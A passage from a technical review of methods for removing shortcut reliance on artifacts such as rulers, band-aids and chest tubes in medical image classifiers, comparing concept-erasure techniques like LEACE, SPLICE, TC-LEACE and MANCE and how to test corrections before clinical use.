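Some of this follows from the design of the test. The swap never touches the class token, so in a transformer that predicts from this token, a swap after the last block cannot change the prediction. The informative result is how early the loss of control begins. When Wang and Lu enlarged the swapped area, the lock-in came later but still occurred, so the cue's effect had spread well beyond its immediate surroundings. For Waterbirds, the "cue-free" copy has the opposite background, so the measured effect includes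 both the loss of the old background and the influence of the new one.

A developer who edits only the positions under a ruler should therefore do so fairly early in the network. This problem affects P-ClArC less when it edits every position, but the method still needs the same direction to be correct at every position.

### Undetectable but still influential

Wang and Lu also tested whether linear erasure stops a network from relying on a cue. They fitted INLP and LEACE on data in which the cue was balanced across the classes, so the erasers could not exploit an association between cue and class. They applied the edits at one layer, either at the cue's position or at every position, and kept the classifier frozen. They then trained a separate linear classifier to detect the cue in the activations just before the output, with chance accuracy at 50%.

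They measured reliance by comparing the corrected prediction with the prediction for the cue-free copy, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The remaining gap is this divergence divided by its value before the correction. It is 1 if the correction leaves the divergence unchanged and 0 if the corrected prediction matches the cue-free one exactly. Worst-group accuracy is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and cue. The figures are averages over both collections and both networks.

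| Correction | Cue detection | Remaining gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 1.00 | 61.8% |
| INLP at the cue's position | 51.8% | 0.31 | 81.8% |
| LEACE at the cue's position | 50.9% | 0.28 | 82.6% |
| LEACE everywhere | 50.4% | 0.27 | 82.1% |
| Evidence Reset | 53.7% | 0.16 | 85.6% |

Linear erasure raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points, but more than a quarter of the gap remained even after erasure had made the cue almost undetectable. The true share of the effect that remained may be larger, because for small differences the divergence grows with the square of the change in probability. A picture with a remaining gap of 0.28 therefore keeps about half of the original shift in its predicted probabilities.

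The gap includes both surviving influence from the cue and any damage the edit does to other information, because both move the prediction away from the cue-free one. Both networks normally end in a linear layer, and the researchers looked for the cue in the activations that enter it. If no linear classifier can find the cue there, the last layer cannot favour one class on average when the cue is present. The remaining gap must then come from damage, or from effects of the cue that differ from picture to picture and cancel out, like those of the white and black rulers. Wang and Lu's figures do not separate the two.

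Evidence Reset, the researchers' method, left the cue slightly easier to detect than LEACE did, but brought the predictions closer to those made without the cue. A low detection rate is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on predictions. Evidence Reset trains two small networks. For each picture, one chooses a layer before the point where the cue's influence becomes fixed, and the other fills in the activations at the cue's position from those around it. The method adds 7% to 8% to the time per picture.

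It also requires a mask of the cue for every new picture. When the researchers cut holes in the Waterbirds masks, removing 40% of their area, the remaining gap rose from 0.15 to 0.61. Enlarging the masks by up to 40% raised it only to 0.26, so an oversized mask is safer than one with holes. A brightness shift would leave no unaffected surroundings to reconstruct from. Wang and Lu tested only images of everyday subjects, and medical images may behave differently.

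### A second artifact with the same information

A correction can completely remove a network's reliance on one artifact but leave its reliance on another. In ISIC2019, Bareeva and colleagues found that band-aids and skin markers were strongly associated with ordinary moles. A network that no longer responds to band-aids can still use a skin marker to classify a lesion as harmless.

UrbanCars allows a direct test because each picture has two cues, the background and an added object. With no correction, worst-group accuracy was 47.7%. Wang and Lu raised it to 68.1% by applying Evidence Reset to the background alone, and to 65.8% by applying it to the object alone. Correcting the background and then the object raised it to 80.1%, so correcting either cue alone had left much of the problem in place.

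They also report that reliance on the untouched cue rose slightly, based on an increase in its remaining gap from 1.00 to 1.04 or 1.05. This is weak evidence, because correcting the background changes the prediction, and that alone can move it further from the prediction for a picture that lacks only the object. The classifier was also frozen, so it could not have learned to rely more on the untouched cue.

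Further training can make the model rely more on a remaining artifact. Suppose a ruler and an ink mark each appear in every training image with the disease and in no others, and the head's output is half the ruler feature plus half the ink feature. If the developer projects out the ruler's direction and leaves the head frozen, an ink mark still raises the output by 0.5. If the developer then refits the head on the same images, the ink mark alone can predict every diagnosis, and its weight rises from 0.5 to 1. A healthy patient with an ink mark would receive the same score as a patient with the disease. With a linear head, a strong RR-ClArC penalty on the ruler's direction would have the same result.

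## Can a correction spare the disease information?

Plain projection edits every image without taking the diagnosis into account. Researchers have tried to reduce the damage to disease information by editing fewer images, or by choosing the direction or the projection more carefully. The table lists five such methods and the medical images they were tested on in the studies below.

| Method | How it tries to limit the damage | Medical images |
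|---|---|---|
| R-ClArC | Edits only images that seem to need it | Skin lesions, frozen head |
| Orthogonalised directions | Turns the estimated concept directions away from each other | None |
| SPLICE | Preserves the average difference between diseased and healthy patients | Chest X-rays, new heads only |
| TC-LEACE | Removes the artifact's direction within each diagnosis | Chest X-rays, new heads only |
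| MANCE | Keeps edited activations close to those of real inputs | None |

### Correcting only some images

Bareeva and colleagues call their method Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC). The network first processes an image as usual, and a rule then selects which artifacts to remove, if any. If the rule selects none, the original prediction stands. Otherwise, P-ClArC removes the directions for the selected artifacts, and the head runs again on the edited activations.

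They tested three rules:

- The class condition removes an artifact only when the network predicts a diagnosis associated with it. Band-aids in ISIC2019 go with ordinary moles, for example, so a prediction of melanoma suggests that a band-aid has not misled the network.
- The artifact condition removes an artifact only when an SVM detects it in the activations.
- The combined rule requires both.

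Under the artifact condition, the SVM's filter direction detects the artifact, and the pattern direction removes it. A clean photograph of pale skin may score high along the pattern direction for light reflections, but the correction leaves it unchanged if the SVM can distinguish pale skin from a reflection.

The researchers applied these rules to band-aids, skin markers and reflections in ISIC2019. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean photographs, then on photographs that naturally contain one of the artifacts.

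| Network | Uncorrected | Every image edited | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 / 80.4 | 61.0 / 80.4 | 83.3 / 80.4 | 83.0 / 82.1 | 83.0 / 80.4 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 / 78.6 | 63.8 / 76.8 | 78.2 / 78.6 | 79.2 / 82.1 | 79.2 / 83.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 83.9 | 51.5 / 60.7 | 78.6 / 58.9 | 83.5 / 60.7 | 84.4 / 58.9 |

With both conditions, no network lost more than one percentage point of accuracy on clean photographs, whereas editing every image lowered accuracy by 16 to 34 points. Editing every image harmed EfficientNet-B0 most. Its accuracy fell to 51.5% and its F1 score to 8.5%, the same results a network would get by labelling every lesion an ordinary mole, if the F1 score weights all eight diagnoses equally.

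The results on photographs with an artifact are much less encouraging. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 56 photographs, so VGG16's gain of 5.3 points would be three photographs. EfficientNet-B0 fell from 47 correct answers to 33 with both conditions, no better than when the researchers edited every image. The conditions protect patients whose images do not trigger the edit, but images with the artifact still undergo the same damaging projection. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

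Accuracy on these photographs is also a poor test of whether the shortcut has gone. The artifacts tend to appear with particular diagnoses, so a network that relies on them will often be right. The researchers therefore pasted reflections into all test photographs, which gave these accuracies:

| Network | Uncorrected | Every image edited | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
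| ResNet18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

The combined rule, which did little harm on clean photographs, barely improved ResNet18 and helped VGG16 much less than the unconditional edit did. With the artifact condition, ResNet18 did worse than the uncorrected network, although the paper reports that R-ClArC consistently beat the uncorrected networks on these photographs. The class condition raised the accuracy of all three networks, but EfficientNet-B0's F1 score fell from 57.1% to 53.0%, which suggests that it did worse on some less common diagnoses.

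VGG16 probably gained so little because its SVM missed many of the pasted reflections. Under the artifact condition, the share of heatmap relevance on the reflection fell only from 46.3% to 38.6%, but it fell to 21.1% when the researchers edited every photograph. The same SVM was 93.4% accurate on held-out photographs, but labeling every photograph clean could be right 83% of the time, because the SVMs' data contained up to five clean photographs for each one with the artifact.

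False alarms matter too, especially when the artifact is rare. If 200 of 10,000 photographs contain a reflection, a detector that finds 92% of the reflections and wrongly flags 8% of the clean photographs will flag 184 photographs with a reflection and 784 without one. About four out of five edits will then fall on clean photographs. Editing a flagged photograph only when the model also predicts a particular class avoids some of these unnecessary edits.

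### When a condition hides a failed edit

A conditional correction can also keep clean accuracy high by changing nothing. Bareeva and colleagues also tried the rules on the ten classes of computer-generated birds, only one of which had the ten added background objects. The class condition allowed an edit only when the network predicted that class.

Projecting out all ten objects reduced ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%, but projecting only when both conditions held left it at 93.3%. The accuracy and F1 score after plain projection are consistent with a network that assigns every picture to the class with the objects. The class condition permits an edit only when the network has already chosen that class, so the edit cannot have changed any answers. With both conditions, all four reported accuracy and F1 scores are the same as for the uncorrected network. VGG16's scores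 did not change either, although plain projection had cut its clean accuracy from 91.8% to 4.6%.

EfficientNet-B0 failed differently. With both conditions, its clean accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.6% before the correction and 10.7% after plain projection. But its accuracy on birds with the added objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5%, which is consistent with a drop from 64 correct answers to 1 among 66 pictures. Removing a shortcut could explain only part of this fall, because a network that had merely stopped using the objects should have recognised these birds about as often as other birds of their class.

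R-ClArC's best result came from the two-class test with the green box. With both conditions, ResNet18's accuracy on pictures with the box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%, and its clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The test favoured the method because the box appeared only with class A birds and projection made this network classify every bird as class A, so any edited picture with a box would be classified correctly. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, accuracy with the box stayed at 27.3% and 6.1%.

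A conditional edit also introduces a sudden jump in the model's output. In the earlier ruler example, projection lowered the output by 1.68. If two nearly identical photographs fall on opposite sides of the SVM's boundary, only one gets this reduction, so their diagnoses may differ.

Applying the correction only to images that contain the artifact also cannot help a patient whose image lacks it. For example, a model that relies on chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung may miss an untreated case because the X-ray shows no tube. The correction would not be applied to that X-ray, so the model would still miss the collapsed lung.

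### Forcing directions apart

If the damage comes from a direction that mixes the artifact with other concepts, a better direction should reduce it for every patient. Erogullari and colleagues estimate many concept directions together and penalise any overlap between them. They minimise

Σ_i (fit error of hᵢ) + α Σ_{i≠j} cos²(hᵢ, hⱼ).

The fit error measures how well the concept's label and its direction hᵢ predict the activations, as in the pattern estimator. The overlap penalty is zero when all directions are at right angles to each other. A developer can multiply the cosine of selected pairs by a factor β before squaring, so β = 100 makes a pair count 10,000 times as much in the penalty.

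The weight α has to balance the two terms. If it is very large, the directions are likely to become random perpendicular ones that no longer represent the concepts. For VGG16 on celebrity portraits, values between 10⁻⁴ and 1 made the directions almost perpendicular without reducing how well their scores detected the concepts. In a separate run, detection of pale skin improved most and detection of youth worsened most.

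The researchers also tested the directions on the network described earlier, which associated blond hair with a timestamp that often appeared beside a white box. Projecting out the ordinary pattern direction had reduced accuracy on clean portraits and improved it only slightly on those with a timestamp. After the researchers separated the timestamp's direction from those of the box and the 40 labelled attributes, the projection worked well on both test sets. Heatmaps of the timestamp score also concentrated on the timestamp instead of including the box.

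One of the 40 attributes was blond hair, the class that the network had to predict. The penalty therefore pushed the timestamp's direction away from the directions of both the class and the box. A medical equivalent would include the disease among the concepts.

### Does this separate the underlying features?

The penalty changes the estimated directions but not the network's activations. Whether the new directions are better depends on where the overlap came from.

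In the earlier example, where the ruler's effect is (2, 0) and the disease's is (0, 2), unequal disease rates turned the estimated ruler direction into (2, 1). If half of the images contain a ruler, the estimated disease direction is (1, 2) by the same reasoning. The cosine between the two estimates is 0.8. If the penalty turns them away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), the true directions of the two effects.

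Now suppose the network itself uses overlapping features. The ruler's effect is still (2, 0), but the disease's effect is (1.2, 1.6), and both estimates are perfect. The cosine between the two effects is 0.6. Making the estimated directions perpendicular turns each by 18 degrees, so the ruler's direction becomes (0.95, −0.32) instead of the correct (1, 0). Projecting it out preserves 95% of the disease's effect, compared with 80% for the correct direction, but it leaves 32% of the ruler's effect. What remains of the ruler's effect points the same way as what remains of the disease's and is a third as large, so a ruler would change the head's output as a mild form of the disease would.

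Forcing directions apart can therefore correct a bias in the estimates, but it cannot separate features that the network shares between concepts. The cosine between the directions does not distinguish these two cases, and in this example it is higher in the case where the method works. The alignment test with inserted artifacts can distinguish them. Erogullari and colleagues instead checked the directions by detection accuracy, which poorly predicts how well a direction will work in a correction.

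There is some evidence that real concepts can be separable. In a generative model of faces, moving the activations along the ordinary "necktie" direction added a necktie but also a moustache and eyeglasses, while the separated direction added the necktie without them. This evidence is limited to a few example pictures, however, and a necktie and a moustache occupy different parts of a portrait. A suspicious colour in a lesion and the tone of the surrounding skin may be harder to separate.

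### Preserving the average disease difference

SPLICE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, accepts the overlap and changes the projection instead. Let h be the pattern direction of the artifact, and let g be the difference between the average activations of diseased and healthy patients. SPLICE requires

Ph = 0 and Pg = g.

The condition Ph = 0 prevents linear classifiers from detecting the artifact in the activations, as in LEACE. The condition Pg = g preserves the average difference in activations between diseased and healthy patients, and therefore the covariance between the activations and the diagnosis. Among all matrices P that satisfy both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least on average.

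The solution again whitens the activations, projects them and reverses the whitening:

P = W⁻¹V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

The columns of U span every direction perpendicular to the whitened artifact direction Wh. The columns of V span the whitened disease direction Wg and every direction perpendicular to both Wh and Wg. The projection is oblique because it moves points along Wh onto a surface that contains Wg, and Wh and Wg need not be perpendicular.

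In the example with h = (2, 1) and g = (1, 2), the two conditions leave only one possible matrix:

Pa = g(2a₂ − a₁)/3.

Setting a = h gives zero, and setting a = g returns g. The table shows how this affects a frozen head that outputs the value of neuron 2, which originally did not depend on the ruler.

| Edit | Effect of the disease on the output | Effect of a ruler on the output | Standard deviation of the noise |
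|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean projection | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.89 |
| LEACE | 1.75 | −0.88 | 0.98 |
| SPLICE | 2.67 | −1.33 | 1.49 |

SPLICE keeps the average difference between diseased and healthy patients at 2, but it raises the disease's own effect to 2.67. The increase offsets the effect of the ruler, which now lowers the output by 1.33 and is more common among diseased patients by 50 percentage points. After each of the three edits, the ruler's effect is minus half of the disease's effect, because each edit guards a concept associated with the disease. A diseased patient with a ruler therefore still looks healthier than an equally ill patient without one.

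### Why refitting cancels the benefit

The three edits in the table delete the same direction, so each preserves only the combination 2a₂ − a₁. They differ in how they write this combination back into the two neurons. Refitting a linear head can undo this difference, so the ratio of the disease's effect to the noise is 1.79 for all three.

The refitting theorem of Holstege and colleagues extends this to any number of neurons. An invertible linear map converts one set of edited activations into the other, so every linear head on one set has an equivalent head on the other. SPLICE therefore offers no benefit if the developer refits a linear head without penalising the size of its weights.

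SPLICE can have an advantage when the head is frozen or when training penalises large weights. If a projection shrinks the disease information, a refitted head needs large weights to recover it, and the penalty discourages them. SPLICE avoids this shrinkage, at least for the average difference.

The researchers tested this on short biographies, with "professor" as the task label and gender as the concept to remove. They varied how often being male coincided with being a professor in the training data, then tested the classifiers on biographies in which the two were unrelated. When gender and the task label agreed in 90% of the training examples, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the task's covariance with the activations, and SAL, which is equivalent to mean projection here, kept 0.1%. SPLICE kept all of it by design. A head refitted with a weight penalty was more accurate after SPLICE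 than after the other two methods, but this advantage vanished as the researchers weakened the penalty, which is what their theorem predicts.

The advantage also depends on a strong association. On the full collection of 28 professions, where the association with gender is weaker, accuracy with a frozen head was 81.1% for both SPLICE and LEACE and 78.4% for SAL. After refitting, all three were between 81.5% and 81.6%.

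Frozen language models gave more varied results. The researchers tried to stop Llama models from using stereotypes about professions when choosing between "he" and "she", while keeping factual clues such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a one-unit rise in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. This factor was 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. All three methods reduced the factor for stereotypes from 3.6 to between 0.79 and 0.85, where 1 means no influence.

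SPLICE therefore protected the factual information better than the other methods, but also exaggerated it. Applying SPLICE to the last nine layers raised the factor to 78.2. A diagnostic head would face a similar risk, because an exaggerated signal can move patients across a fixed alarm threshold as easily as a weakened one.

The side effect is visible in a test on portraits. The researchers applied SPLICE directly to the pixels to remove smiles while preserving glasses, in a sample where the two usually occurred together. It darkened the glasses of people who were not smiling and lightened the area around the eyes of smiling people without glasses. As with the ruler, the edit adds evidence of glasses to people who aren't smiling and removes it from people who are, so that the two groups look alike on average.

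### When the two directions coincide

SPLICE has no solution if the artifact's direction and the disease's direction are parallel, because the same vector would have to both become zero and stay unchanged. This happens when a ruler appears in every image with the disease and no others. It can also happen when the network represents both along the same line.

Nearly parallel directions are also a problem. If the angle between h and g is φ, any edit that meets both conditions must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/sin φ, because it has to turn the part of g perpendicular to h, which has length ‖g‖ sin φ, into the whole of g. This minimum is 1.7 at 37 degrees, as in the example, and more than 11 at 5 degrees, where the edit magnifies the noise along with the signal. SPLICE is therefore least reliable when artifact and disease almost always appear together, which is also where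 it is most needed.

He and colleagues tested SPLICE, which they call SPLINCE, in an additional analysis of the New Zealand chest X-rays. With refitted linear heads, its results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009, which agrees with the theorem. They did not test it with a frozen diagnostic head, so its main potential advantage remains untested in medicine.

### Removing the artifact within each diagnosis

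He and colleagues avoid the forced shift by no longer requiring patients with and without the artifact to have the same average over the whole collection. Their method, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), compares patients with and without a chest tube twice, once among those with a collapsed lung and once among those without one. It then removes both differences, using the same whitening as LEACE.

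Unequal disease rates then cannot distort the directions, as with the balanced groups described earlier. In the ruler example, both comparisons give the correct direction, (2, 0), and TC-LEACE leaves the output of neuron 2 unchanged.

TC-LEACE needs both labels only to compute the edit. The edit is then the same linear calculation for every image, so it works on a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown.

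On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced a new linear head's AUROC for a collapsed lung by 0.042, about a quarter as much as LEACE did. It also removed most of the disadvantage for treated patients. The comparison below is with patients with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

| Activations | AUROC for treated minus AUROC for untreated collapsed lungs |
|---|---|
| Unedited | +0.063 |
| LEACE | −0.194 |
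| TC-LEACE | +0.033 |

The positive value for unedited activations is consistent with a head that uses the tube as a shortcut. TC-LEACE roughly halved this value, whereas LEACE made it large and negative.

TC-LEACE did not leave noticeably more information about the tube in the activations than LEACE did. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest classifiers detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after TC-LEACE, down from 0.870 before either edit. Both methods therefore leave a good deal of information about the tube that a nonlinear head could use. With a small nonlinear head, diagnostic AUROC was only 0.006 higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

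TC-LEACE is weakest for the smallest group, X-rays with a tube but no collapsed lung. Only about 100 of these were available to estimate one of its two directions in a space of 768 features. For that group, a linear classifier could still detect the tube in new images with an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.608 after LEACE. TC-LEACE also helps little when the association is weak. On portraits, it removed about two thirds of the loss from comparisons between people who differed in the erased attribute, but only for the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations. For the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it deletes two directions instead of one.

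### Staying close to real activations

MANCE (Manifold Aware Concept Erasure) looks for a separate edit for each image. Avitan and colleagues assume that the activations of real inputs occupy a small, curved region of activation space, called a manifold. An edit that moves an image's activations out of this region could damage unlabelled information, so MANCE allows movement only in directions that the activations of similar inputs support.

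It starts by training a small nonlinear network to detect the concept. For each image, it then

1. computes the gradient of the detector's output and scales it to length 1, giving u;
2. finds the most similar unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary, which form the columns of a matrix B;
3. keeps only the part of u along those directions, with more weight where the neighbours vary more:

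   d = B diag(σ) Bᵀu,

   where σ lists how widely the neighbours spread along each direction;
4. scales d to length 1 and moves the image's activations along it:

   a′ = a − λ(d · a)d.

The method limits the step size λ so that each step moves the activations by at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. It runs for 60 rounds and retrains the detector every eight rounds, because an edit that works against one detector may leave traces that another can detect.

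MANCE can also remove concept information that another method leaves behind. Avitan and colleagues tested this on all 39 combinations of the same 13 language models and three concepts, with a second concept to preserve in each. When removing gender, for example, they checked whether a classifier could still identify a person's profession. They allowed accuracy on the second concept to fall by at most one percentage point. Under this limit, adding MANCE to LEACE reduced a nonlinear classifier's margin over the majority guess for the removed concept from 19.1 to 1.5 points. Adding it to INLP reduced the margin from 15.2 to 1.8 points.

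Their strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and the variance step described earlier. It left 1.6 points and met the one-point limit in 33 of the 39 combinations. A version that could move activations in any direction left 5.7 points and met the limit in only 20. The researchers attribute the improvement to the restriction to natural directions, but the unrestricted version also used one fixed step size for all inputs, so part of the improvement may come from adapting the step to each input.

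A correction that stays near real activations can still fail to separate an artifact from a disease. If almost every patient whose image contains a ruler is ill, neighbouring images may differ in both the ruler and the disease, and the permitted directions will mix the two. The earlier portrait results fit this concern, since they were much worse for closely related attributes. The damage limit also covers only the concepts that someone has labelled and checked, so a developer who checks only for pneumonia would not notice damage to the signs of a small tumour.

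MANCE may be harder to use in a hospital than a fixed projection. On one language model, fitting and applying it took about eight minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with under four seconds for LEACE. To correct a new patient's image, it must also search stored activations from earlier patients for similar ones. Avitan and colleagues warn that the estimate of natural directions gets worse where examples are sparse, as they would be for images that show both a rare disease and a rare artifact.

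## How should a correction be tested before clinical use?

Overall accuracy is a weak test of a corrected model, because a correction can harm a small group of patients without changing overall accuracy much. Suppose a model detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and a developer has corrected it so that pacemakers no longer influence the result. The table shows invented results from a test on 1,000 patients.

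| Group | Patients | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50 | 47 (94%) | 35 (70%) |
| Enlarged heart, no pacemaker | 150 | 120 (80%) | 120 (80%) |
| Normal heart, pacemaker | 20 | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Normal heart, no pacemaker | 780 | 741 (95%) | 741 (95%) |
| All | 1,000 | 922 (92.2%) | 910 (91.0%) |

The corrected model misses 12 more enlarged hearts, all in patients with a pacemaker. Sensitivity in that group falls by 24 points, but the group contains only 5% of the patients, so overall accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If the correction also prevented 12 false alarms among the 780 patients in the largest group, overall accuracy would not change. The developer should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately for patients with and without a pacemaker.

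An uncorrected shortcut can go unnoticed in the same way. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a ResNet-18 to find breast cancer metastases in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. One hospital supplied 98% of the healthy images, and the other supplied 98% of the images with cancer. The network classified 99.0% of validation images correctly when they had the same imbalance. On a test set split equally among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group.

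Each group also has to be large enough. With 50 patients, a sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Running both versions of the model on the same X-rays gives a more precise comparison, because only the changed answers count. If 12 answers go from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a result that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tests. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each of the rarest groups, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They considered this too unreliable for choosing settings.

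Balancing the test set does not always expose a shortcut if the developer reports only one overall score. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* describes networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs, using CheXpert images in which 95% of patients were either men with the disease or women without it. The AUROC was 0.79 on both the original test set and one in which sex and disease were unrelated. It fell to 0.46 when the researchers reversed the association, so that most patients with the disease were women.

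Even without a known artifact, an overall score may partly reflect how easy the patients are to tell apart. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) compares scores on an ordinary test set with scores on patients matched by clinical context. On the matched patients, the AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.666 for enlarged hearts and from 0.923 to 0.852 for fluid around the lungs. Matching also makes the task harder for a model that uses no shortcut, so the drop does not directly measure shortcut learning.

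### Calibration and other diseases

A model is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of disease. For example, 30% of patients with a score of 30% should have the disease. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that ordinary calibration can reward a shortcut. Suppose that half of patients have a collapsed lung, and that 75% of them have a chest tube, compared with 25% of the other patients. If the lungs in an X-ray give no clue, a model that is calibrated both for patients with a tube and for those without should give a score of 75% when there is a tube and 25% when there is not.

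To remove this difference, they convert each score r from the disease rate π in its group to a common rate π*:

r′ = (π*/π) r / [(π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)].

With π* = 0.5, the scores of 75% and 25% both become 50%. A developer should therefore check calibration on test images in which the disease is equally common with and without a tube, or weight the images to make it so. Kina and Petersen found that an uncorrected classifier tested this way was overconfident for patients with a tube and underconfident for the rest. A corrected model should be calibrated in both groups. On ordinary hospital data, it would seem to underestimate the risk of patients with a tube, because it no longer uses the tube as evidence of disease.

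The developer should repeat these checks for diseases that the correction did not target, since a projection changes the input to every output of the model. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that small changes to X-rays, such as a slight blur, altered the average AUROC for three findings by only about 0.001. Two of these findings are large, since an enlarged heart is visible from its width relative to the chest and fluid in the lungs changes a large area. The third label, lung lesions, combined large masses with small nodules. The test therefore needs a separate set of small lesions, because an average over these findings could hide a failure to detect them.

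### What the usual measures miss

The TCAV score can look good after a correction along the wrong direction. Suppose that the artifact's true direction is (1, 0), the developer's estimate is v = (0.8, 0.6), and a linear head has weights (1, 0). Projecting off v changes the weights to

(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48).

The slope along v is now zero, but the slope along the true direction is 0.36, so the artifact keeps 36% of its effect. To avoid this problem, Pahde and colleagues recompute the TCAV score after the correction, using the change in activations they measure when they add the artifact to each image.

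TCAV counts only the signs of the slopes, so its score would stay at 1.00 even if a correction reduced every slope from 1 to 0.01. The average size of the slopes is more informative, but it measures only the effect of very small changes along the concept direction. In the earlier test on a Vision Transformer, that average fell to zero while most of the artifact's effect on accuracy remained.

Heatmaps are useless for an artifact that covers the whole image, such as a brightness shift. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that heatmaps can miss sensitivity to colour or to a change of scale, and cannot highlight something that is absent. For example, a model that treats the lack of a chest tube as a sign of health is most likely to miss disease in patients without a tube, and their images contain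 no tube for a heatmap to highlight.

A probe is a classifier trained to detect the artifact in the activations. It shows whether the information is there, but the head may not use it. In the CheXpert experiment on sex and fluid around the lungs, two corrections reached AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85 on the test set with the reversed association. The first showed the network rare combinations of sex and disease more often during training. The second also penalised statistical dependence between the features used for disease and those used for sex. A probe that compared each image with its 30 nearest neighbours detected sex with 67% accuracy after the first correction and 54% after the second. The first network therefore diagnosed the disease about as well as the second, although it contained more information about sex.

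A probe's failure to detect information is also weak evidence that the information is gone if the probe tested the wrong tokens. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, probes on the class token often could not detect small changes to the image. Whenever they failed, probes on the patch tokens at the changed spot detected the changes with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Information left in patch tokens before the last layer can still affect the diagnosis, because later layers may pass it to the class token.

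### Tests that can expose a failed correction

The most direct test, which Wang and Lu used, compares the model's score for its chosen class on the same image with and without the artifact. This can reveal an influence too weak to change the diagnosis. The developer should look at individual images as well as the average, because opposite effects, like those of the white and black rulers, can cancel out in the average. Adding a pacemaker to X-rays of normal hearts tests for false alarms, and removing one from X-rays of enlarged hearts tests for missed cases. For a brightness shift, the developer can try several strengths.

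Editing an image can itself change the model's output. Wang and Lu excluded pairs in which the edit failed, altered other content or left obvious traces. Another control is to paste a neutral patch of the same size in the same place. If a patch of plain skin lowers a melanoma score as much as a band-aid does, the band-aid's effect probably comes from covering the lesion.

Probes remain useful for finding information that a later change to the head could use. The developer has to train new probes after the edit, because the edit may disable an old probe without removing the information. A linear probe tests what a linear head could use, and a nonlinear probe can detect information that linear erasure leaves behind. Training separate probes for patients with and without the disease prevents them from detecting the artifact merely through its association with the diagnosis.

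The probes should also use the same kind of activations as the head. After Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to RAD-DINO, a linear probe could still detect sex with an AUROC of 0.683. They suggest this may be because they fitted LEACE on individual records but trained the probes on each patient's average. A patient with many X-rays counts many times among the records but only once among the patient averages, so making the group averages equal across records does not guarantee that they are equal across patients.

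If removing the artifact's direction lowers accuracy, removing random directions instead can help explain why. If accuracy falls as much with a random direction, edits of that size probably disrupt the frozen head. If it falls only with the artifact's direction, the loss comes from something specific to that direction, which may be the shortcut itself or information about disease. In a layer with 512 features, a random direction contains on average 1/512 of the total variance, and the artifact's direction may contain far more. For a fair comparison, the developer should therefore choose random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the artifact's direction. When a correction involves further training, the equivalent control is the same amount of training without the penalty, which Dreyer and colleagues used as their baseline.

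Testing on images from another hospital shows whether the correction works with different equipment and patients. It can reveal that the direction fitted only the original scanner, or that the model uses a second shortcut that was useful only at the first hospital. But good results elsewhere do not prove that the original shortcut is gone, because most hospitals treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a model that relies on tubes may do well at all of them. The developer also needs separate results from the new hospital for patients with and without a collapsed lung, each with and without a tube.

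### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A correction should also do better than a simple alternative that uses the same labels. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes one such alternative, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The developer freezes the feature extractor and trains a new final layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each of the four groups (with or without the disease, and with or without the artifact). The artifact is then equally common in images with and without the disease, so it no longer helps to predict the diagnosis by itself.

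DFR can preserve more information about disease than projection because it allows the artifact to keep some effect on the output. In the earlier example of shared features, a ruler changes the activations by (2, 0) and the disease changes them by (1.2, 1.6). Projecting off the ruler's direction left an AUROC of 0.871 on clean images. If half of the images in each diagnosis contain a ruler, the best linear classifier by squared error has weights proportional to (0.6, 1.6). Its AUROC on clean images is 0.913, but a ruler still raises its output by more than a third as much as the disease does.

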